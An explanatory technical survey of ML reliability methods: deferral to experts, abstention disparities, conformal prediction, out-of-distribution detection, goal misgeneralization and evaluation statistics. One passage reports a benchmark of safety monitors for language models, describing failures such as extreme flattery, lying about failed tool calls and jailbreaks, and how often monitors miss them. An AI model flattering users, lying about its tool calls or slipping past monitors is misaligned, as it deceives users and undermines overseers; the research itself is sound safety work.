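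A reviewer's reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the reviewer's recent record when deciding whether to defer. It can learn only from cases it has already deferred, and only once someone has checked the reviewer's answers. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed a standard system that ignored time, but all the reviewers were simulated.

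Handing the whole case to an expert can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an example in which a model uses vital signs while an expert relies on the patient's spoken history. Either may be wrong about a patient whose diagnosis would be clear from the vital signs and history together. It is then better to ask the expert for the history and add it to the model's inputs.

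### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups of people. To explain this, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define a prediction's margin as its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins near zero. Whether accuracy then rises or falls depends on how many of the remaining confident predictions are right and how many are wrong.

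Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right for 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the model abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 90% to 98% in the first group and falls from 40% to 32% in the second. With margins distributed this way, abstaining raises a group's accuracy only if the model was already right for more than half of the group.

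Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets with known shortcuts, and average accuracy rose on all five. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender, accuracy fell in the worst-served group. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In another dataset, of chest X-rays, a model can detect fluid around the lung from the tube that doctors use to drain it, so it tends to miss patients without a tube, who may not have been treated.

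When the researchers instead trained models to have similar accuracy in every group, abstention improved accuracy in each group. This training method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

The effect also occurs on datasets that weren't designed to be difficult. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstention raised a random forest's accuracy at predicting income from 78% to 83% but made it less fair across demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found a milder pattern in models that predict students' answers. With an overall abstention rate of 20%, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender, but it rose with age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. Groups with similar abstention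 rates can still differ in how accurate the remaining predictions are, so a team needs to plot error against answer rate separately for each group.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can list the labels that remain plausible. Conformal prediction builds these lists from any trained model and a set of labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard procedure, called split conformal prediction:

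1. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is higher when label *y* fits input *x* less well. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for *y*.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the *n* calibration cases.
3. For a miss rate of α, sort these scores and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most *q*.

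With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If *q* is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. An image with probabilities of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for fox gets the set {cat}, and one with 50%, 40% and 10% gets {cat, dog}.

### Why the sets reach 90%

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from a single distribution are exchangeable. Because the model is already fixed, the 100 scores (99 for the calibration cases and one for the new case's true label) are exchangeable too.

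If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any position from smallest to largest among the 100. If it is in position *r*, then *r* − 1 calibration scores are below it. The true label is in the set if the new score is below the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below it. That means *r* ≤ 90, which has probability 90/100.

The same argument gives a coverage of *k*/(*n* + 1) for any *n* and α, provided *k* is no larger than *n*. Because *k* comes from rounding up,

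1 − α ≤ P(true label in set) < 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

Ties can only raise the coverage. With fewer than nine calibration cases and a 90% target, *k* is larger than *n*, so the only valid choice is to return every label.

The proof holds regardless of the model's quality, but how useful the sets are depends on it. If the scores were random numbers, each set would be a random selection of about 90% of the labels. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore consider the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

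For classification, using 1 minus the predicted probability of the true label as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by using the total probability of all labels from the most likely down to the true one as the score.

For regression, the simplest score is the absolute error. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets an interval of 3 to 9 days, and every other patient's interval is equally wide. To make the width vary by patient, developers can train a model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each patient's stay, then use the calibration cases to widen or narrow every interval by the same amount.

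### What the 90% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over cases. A 90% target is met, for example, if the sets contain the true label for 95% of patients in four fifths of the population and for 70% in the rest, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the true label for a group that makes up 90% of people and never contain it for everyone else. Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input only by returning sets too large to be useful.

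The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. A hospital has only one such sample, so its long-run coverage depends on which cases that sample contains. With 99 calibration cases, this coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

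The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases that look easy. Suppose a yes-or-no model returns one label for 80% of patients and both labels for the other 20%, whom the hospital sends to a doctor. The two-label sets always contain the true label, so for overall coverage of 90%, the single labels need to be right only 70/80 = 87.5% of the time. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) deals with this by calibrating two thresholds, one that decides which cases to accept and another that sets the size of the prediction sets for the accepted cases.

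Correct coverage on today's data also doesn't show which features the model relies on. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this with two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature. The feature is always zero in the certification data, so the models have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage there. When a shift makes the feature nonzero, one of them fails. The X-ray marker would cause the same problem if it never appeared on films at the hospital that tested the model.

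### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

Group-wise conformal prediction runs the procedure separately for each group. If 50 of 1,000 calibration patients are on dialysis, the threshold for dialysis patients is the 46th smallest of their 50 scores. Coverage then averages at least 90% within each group, but it can be lower for some patients in the group. The team has to choose the groups in advance and know each new patient's group, and a threshold based on only 50 cases is less stable.

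Class-wise conformal prediction guarantees coverage for each true label, which matters for rare diagnoses. If 5% of patients have an aggressive cancer, prediction sets that always omit it can still reach 90% coverage overall. The true class of a new case is unknown, so the method compares each candidate label's score with a threshold computed from calibration cases that had that label. The set includes "aggressive cancer" if that label's score is no higher than the threshold for confirmed aggressive cancers.

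### Repairing the sets after a shift

Under covariate shift, old cases can still be useful if analysts weight them to match the new population. Each calibration case gets an importance weight *w*(*x*), which is how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model for MRI scans with calibration data that are half infants and half adults, while 95% of the patients in use are adults. Each infant then gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. For a new input *x*, calibration case *i* counts as

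*w*(*X*ᵢ) / [Σⱼ *w*(*X*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)],

and *q* is the score at which the running total of these shares reaches 90%.

The guarantee is exact if the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, the weights are correct, and every kind of new input could also have appeared in the old data. Analysts usually have to estimate the weights, which makes the coverage approximate. Weighting also makes the threshold less stable. In the MRI example, 100 calibration cases provide about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones.

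If the data change gradually, developers can give more weight to recent cases or use only the latest few hundred. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the damage. Let εᵢ measure how far the distribution behind calibration case *i* is from the current one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and let *w̃*ᵢ be that case's share of the weight. Coverage is then at least

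1 − α − 2Σᵢ *w̃*ᵢεᵢ.

If every case in the window has an εᵢ of at most 0.01, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. The εᵢ are unknown in practice, so the bound helps in choosing weights but can't certify a particular deployment.

Online adjustment, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no assumption about the kind of shift. After each outcome, the system changes the miss rate αₜ that it uses for the next set:

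αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.5 points, so nine successes cancel one miss. Adding up the updates over *T* cases gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(η*T*).

The system returns every label when αₜ reaches 0 and none when it reaches 1, so αₜ can't move far outside that range. If αₜ starts at 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 cases is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of the target for any sequence of data.

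This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the sets can be too small during an outbreak and too large afterwards while coverage still averages 90%. The system must also learn the true outcomes soon enough to make useful adjustments, which is possible for a model that predicts whether a patient will be in intensive care within two days but not for one that predicts ten-year risk.

### Audited conformal prediction

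A team with a few hundred labelled cases from the new environment can calibrate on them directly, which restores average coverage. But the prediction sets that miss the true label may still be concentrated where the old model fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of the new data to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the old model is right about a given input. They use the rest for calibration.

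The team can use the audit model's output to build prediction sets in two ways. For a yes-or-no task, they can use it to replace the old model's probabilities. If the old model predicts "yes" and the audit model gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". Ordinary conformal prediction then guarantees average coverage. Alternatively, the team can group cases by the audit model's output, for example above and below 70%, and guarantee coverage within each group.

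Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new cases came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of 90% on the cases where the old model was unreliable. Retraining the model produced overly large sets that hardly distinguished easy cases from hard ones. The audited versions improved coverage on the unreliable cases with sets about as small as the standard ones. Tests on simulated data and corrupted CIFAR-10 images gave similar results.

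The group guarantee applies to the groups that the audit model identifies, which may differ from the truly unreliable cases. Coverage for a true group can fall below the target by up to (1 + α) times the share of all cases that the audit model misplaces, divided by the true group's share of cases. If the model misplaces 2% of patients and the unreliable group makes up 20%, coverage for that group can fall short of a 90% target (α = 0.1) by up to 1.1 × 0.02/0.2, or 11 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues name the audit model's quality as the main limitation, especially when labels are scarce and the team has to divide them between training and calibration.

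### How many new labels class-wise sets need

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that if any kind of shift is possible, labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs aren't enough to determine the right class-wise thresholds. Suppose a second hospital's X-rays include a cluster of unusual films. Without new labels, a team can tell how large the cluster is, but not whether those patients have the disease. If they do, the threshold for "disease" has to be high enough to include them, but if they don't, that threshold adds "disease" to many prediction sets unnecessarily. Assuming a particular kind of shift can remove the problem. For instance, the old class-wise thresholds remain valid under pure label shift.

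The researchers also measured how well thresholds from old data worked under real shifts, with a target of 90%. Each entry gives the result with one shared threshold, then with class-wise thresholds:

| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class's coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98% → 97% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Clean to corrupted images, 100 classes | 84% → 82% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
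| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97% → 95% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, one dataset to another, 5 classes | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

With clip art, average coverage was 98%, but one class had only 19%, and class-wise thresholds largely solved this problem. With sketches, class-wise thresholds improved coverage for the worst class but nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets, and average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. In the action data, they made almost no difference. The old thresholds gave no advance indication of which result would occur.

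With new labels, a team can set each class's threshold directly. Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labelled cases per class, or 4,440 in total, to guarantee 90% coverage in all 60 classes of another action dataset at once, with 95% confidence. The highest of a class's *m* scores falls short of the required threshold with probability 0.9ᵐ, which can be at most 0.05/120 under the procedure. If a class has fewer than 74 cases, the procedure has to include it in every prediction set. With 79 cases per class, the sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-wise conformal prediction, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149, they were 2.3 times as large. Estimating the thresholds twice as precisely takes about four times as many labels.

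Rare classes require even more labeling. If a diagnosis accounts for 1% of patients, a hospital would have to label about 7,400 randomly chosen patients to find 74 who have it. Searching the records for confirmed cases takes less work, but the thresholds will be wrong if those cases were easier to diagnose than the ones the model will be used on.

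## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees for abstention thresholds and prediction sets apply only if new cases resemble the calibration cases in some specified way. Developers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch inputs that don't. The detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Developers usually build the detector from a trained classifier and its training data, without examples of OOD inputs.

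### New classes and changed appearance

An OOD input may belong to a new class, like the airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, or to a familiar class with a changed appearance, like a cartoon of a cat. The model may still classify the cartoon correctly, and Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to give the same answer despite such changes. A detector that relies on the network's predictions therefore has to find changes that the network was designed to ignore.

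Standard scores are poor at distinguishing familiar classes with a changed appearance from new classes in ordinary photographs. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7 for most of the scores it tested. Small changes in appearance are also hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports near-random detection for small changes and AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.76 for larger ones.

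Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data (a wolf shown to a classifier of dog breeds), from far OOD inputs (a photograph of a brick wall).

### Five common scores

The simplest score is the top softmax probability, max_c *p*(*c*|*x*), with an alarm when it is low. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. The energy score keeps it:

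*E*(*x*) = −ln Σ_c exp(*z*_c),

where *z*_c is the logit for class *c*. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 84.4% and an energy of −3.17. Logits of 0, −2 and −3 give the same probability but an energy of −0.17. The higher energy indicates that the network found little evidence for any class.

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers *e*(*x*) that its last layer converts into logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares these features with the average features μ_c of each class:

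*D*(*x*) = min_c (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the nearest class average along the first feature has a distance of 25. An input 5 units away along the second feature has a distance of only 0.25, because familiar inputs often vary that much along the second feature.

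The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring the distance from *e*(*x*) to the *k*-th closest training example, but the developer has to store the training features and search them for every input.

A generative model can score inputs without class labels. It learns the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training inputs, and the detector flags a new input when its density is low.

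### How benchmarks score detectors

Benchmarks mix familiar test inputs with OOD ones and report the AUROC, with the OOD inputs as the positive cases. Most also set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Papers call this share FPR@95, but it is easier to think of it as a miss rate.

Results depend heavily on the OOD dataset. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors on 14 datasets. These are some of the results, each for whichever detector did best on that dataset and measure:

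| OOD images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a hand-checked set | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The researchers built the last dataset themselves. They reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to a class, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images are hard because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes. The last two rows show that a slightly higher AUROC can come with a much higher miss rate.

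In practice, people must choose a detector before they know which one will work best on their data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that replacing only the underlying vision-language model, which matches images with text, changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons. Detectors that work on images may also not work on other kinds of data. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, detectors performed close to chance when the researchers split the data by physical criteria.

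### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

If 20% of inputs were OOD, the same detector would be right in 83% of its alarms. AUROC and the miss rate are the same in both cases, so neither reveals the problem. When 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%, without the detector missing more OOD inputs, for half the alarms to be right. If the detector instead had the 65% miss rate from the table and its original false-alarm rate, fewer than 7% of its alarms would be right when 1% of inputs are OOD.

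Reviewing flagged inputs can be worthwhile even when most of the flags are false alarms. With the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 10 for an error, 590 reviews cost 590 and prevent errors costing 950 if the model would have been wrong about all 95 OOD inputs. If it would have been wrong about only half of them, the reviews cost more than they save, unless they also catch enough errors on familiar inputs. A shift in a whole batch of data is easier to detect than a single OOD input, because weak evidence from many inputs adds up.

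### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas can't solve the problem. A classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from dogs. Feature scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and uncertainty scores measure whether the model can choose between its classes, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

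In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

To estimate the best result any feature score could achieve, they trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector has no OOD images to train on. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Using the features of a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on one of these datasets was still more than 0.05 below perfect.

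Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they also used irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from a particular OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

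The oracle is linear, so another method might do better. Other work suggests that networks often contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) studied how networks' internal responses change after some of their parts are switched off. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with OOD labels used these responses to distinguish OOD from in-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The main difficulty therefore seems to be knowing which information to use.

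Uncertainty scores have a different weakness because familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard next to a mug, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these familiar images from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also make confident predictions on OOD inputs. Four scores, including the top softmax probability and energy, each had an average miss rate above 60% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

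### Why the usual remedies fall short

Epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy split that reflects disagreement between plausible models, is also a flawed signal, because it shrinks as training data accumulate even though there are just as many kinds of OOD input as before. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples of these classes, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. The effect is easiest to see in a small last layer, whose weights the data soon determine, and it may be weaker in a deep ensemble.

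Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds OOD examples to the training and pushes the model to be uncertain about them. The loss becomes

*L* = *L*_familiar + α *L*_outlier,

where *L*_outlier is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with other photographs as outliers. It detected most kinds of new class better, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also became more than 10% less accurate on familiar classes with a changed appearance. The training had taught it to be unsure about unusual pictures, including many it could otherwise have classified.

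Adding an "other" class has a similar limit. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Generative models don't use class labels, but they measure only how common an input is among familiar data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*), and a generative model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing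 where the OOD data lie.

The density also depends on details that may not matter. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs spread evenly over 1,000 breeds and the cats over 10. A model of breed frequencies assigns each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks more unusual than any cat.

### Where detection still helps

These objections are weaker when developers can foresee the OOD inputs. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how much foresight helps by giving vision-language models a list of names outside the familiar classes. The score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on familiar names:

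*s*(*x*) = Σ_familiar *a*(*x*, *t*) / [Σ_familiar *a*(*x*, *t*) + Σ_outside *a*(*x*, *t*)],

where *a*(*x*, *t*) measures how well image *x* matches name *t*. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best model missed 71.8% of OOD images without outside names. When a language model suggested 20 similar-looking things for each familiar class, the miss rate fell to 51.3%. With the correct names of the OOD objects, it fell to 6.0%. Nobody would have that exact list in advance, but the result shows that the model can separate the images once someone knows what to look for.

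The objections also matter less if the aim is to catch errors. Flagging an ambiguous photograph of a keyboard and a mug is a false alarm for an OOD detector, but it is reasonable to send the photograph for review because the model may well choose the wrong label.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested detectors added to a safety classifier, which judges whether a language model's conversation is unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the classifier's training data, including extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the unsafe ones on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised this to 44.8%. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's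 safety training. The share of these caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. Every method caught less than 20% of the deceptive tool calls and less than 20% of the insecure code.

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Developers who set a threshold on familiar data therefore learn little about how often it will cause false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the monitor flagged only 7.6% of harmless Swahili conversations and caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This fix needs few examples, but it works only for the kinds of harmless input that developers have already noticed.

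### When detection is possible in theory

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if enough examples can bring the detector's error as close as desired to the lowest possible error.

Even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, detection may not be learnable, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two. It becomes learnable if the two are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and as examples accumulate it accepts nearly all familiar ones. This rule is essentially the nearest-neighbour score with a justified threshold.

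Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the density of either one changes no more abruptly than a known limit. In both cases, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough only if the distance between familiar inputs is also limited.

Whether a gap exists between the training data and an unfamiliar input depends on the data and on how the model represents them. A photograph of an airplane is far from any chest X-ray. But the invented hospital's training data start at age 18, and a 17-year-old's record may be almost identical to an 18-year-old's. A network can also remove a gap that exists in its inputs, as the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did with the gap between dogs and cats.

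### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

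An agent that recognised the misplaced coin as unfamiliar could ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports experiments in which the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The baseline handed over control at the start of a randomly chosen share of levels. An ensemble and SVDD, a method that learns a compact boundary around the training data, did no better than the baseline. Two simple rules did best. One asked for help when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in standard OOD benchmarks.

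The confidence threshold may not have detected the misplaced coin either. In an earlier study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent with such a threshold rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, where the level failed to end as usual. In that study, the mentor chose only one action at a time before the agent resumed control, and confidence thresholds did worse than asking at random steps. A mentor who takes over permanently can still complete the level after a late request, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

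Late requests for help are good enough in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. Plaut notes that asking at random steps works only for this reason. If pursuing the wrong goal caused harm, any method that asks after the mistake would get help too late.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a helper on the altered levels to decide when the agent should ask. When the helper was given the screen image, it had the agent ask at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. When given only the agent's internal features, it had the agent ask less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). They concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on those features could detect that the coin had moved.

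### Choosing and validating a detector

If developers can state the limits of the training data, a simple rule is better than a learned score. For example, the hospital's software can withhold predictions for anyone under 18. If developers expect inputs to look different, such as images from a new scanner, making the model work on them is usually more useful than flagging them all. A learned detector is most useful when OOD inputs are likely to cause errors, developers can collect realistic examples of them, and reviewers can handle the false alarms.

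Those examples should come from several sources, because a detector can learn to recognise one source instead of unfamiliarity in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this by fitting linear detectors to networks' features, using examples of OOD data. They tested the detectors on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fitting, then repeated the test with that whole dataset held out:

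| Familiar data | AUROC, same OOD dataset | AUROC, held-out OOD dataset | AUROC, score with nothing fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector scored very well in the usual test, but on an unseen dataset it did worse than a simple score that used no out-of-distribution examples. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the test results this way, so developers can safely do this.

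Errors in the test data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector of unfamiliar documents, well below chance. The test counted memos as OOD, but memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran also cites an audit which found that more than half the images in some popular OOD test sets showed objects from familiar classes.

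The test should also include harmless unfamiliar inputs, like the Swahili conversations, and enough OOD cases to measure the miss rate. With 655 OOD cases, the 95% margin of error for the miss rate is at most 3.9 percentage points. The team can then calculate what share of alarms would be correct if OOD inputs were as frequent as expected. It can also check whether the detector catches more model errors than a threshold on the top softmax probability that flags the same number of inputs for review. The hospital could choose its threshold using records from the maternity ward, test it on records from the burns unit, and count how many flagged patients the model got wrong.

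## Designing tests and experiments that reveal failures

Choosing a threshold, checking calibration and validating a detector all require labelled cases, and labels cost money. If the system is an agent that works on a task for hours, each test run is expensive too. A team on a limited budget has to decide how many cases to test, which ones to label, and what to change between runs.

### Sample size

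Suppose a model is correct on a share *p̂* of *n* independently drawn cases. The standard error of this accuracy estimate is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), and *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples. For 90% accuracy on 400 cases, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases, and a margin of ±1 point at the same accuracy takes about 3,500 cases.

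When a test finds no failures, the usual standard error formula gives zero, as if the system could never fail. But after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without one.

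*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula for confidence intervals can be unreliable in small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%. For example, the formula gives an interval of 85% to 105% for 19 right answers out of 20.

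They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every value of the true accuracy *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy *p̂*, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of *p̂*. For 19 correct out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely is almost the same. Both take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation even when the sample might be large enough.

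Small samples are also more common than the total size of a benchmark suggests, because a claim about one category is supported only by the problems in that category. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath had about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

### Related cases, paired comparisons and repeated tests

Cases that resemble each other carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the 400 questions come in groups of five, with each group about a different passage of text. If the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, and the margin of error rises from 3 points to 5. Several scans of one patient or several runs of an agent on one task create the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction still gave intervals that were too narrow in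 small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every sample size they tried.

Testing two models on the same cases usually reduces the margin of error for the difference between them, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose an old model gets 360 of 400 cases right and a new one gets 370. If each had its own 400 cases, the difference of 2.5 points would have a margin of error of 3.9 points. On shared cases, only the disagreements matter. If the new model alone is right on 12 cases and the old one alone on 2, the margin falls to 1.8 points. With so few disagreements, an exact test is wise. If each model were equally likely to be the one that was right in a disagreement, 14 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only 1.3% of the time.

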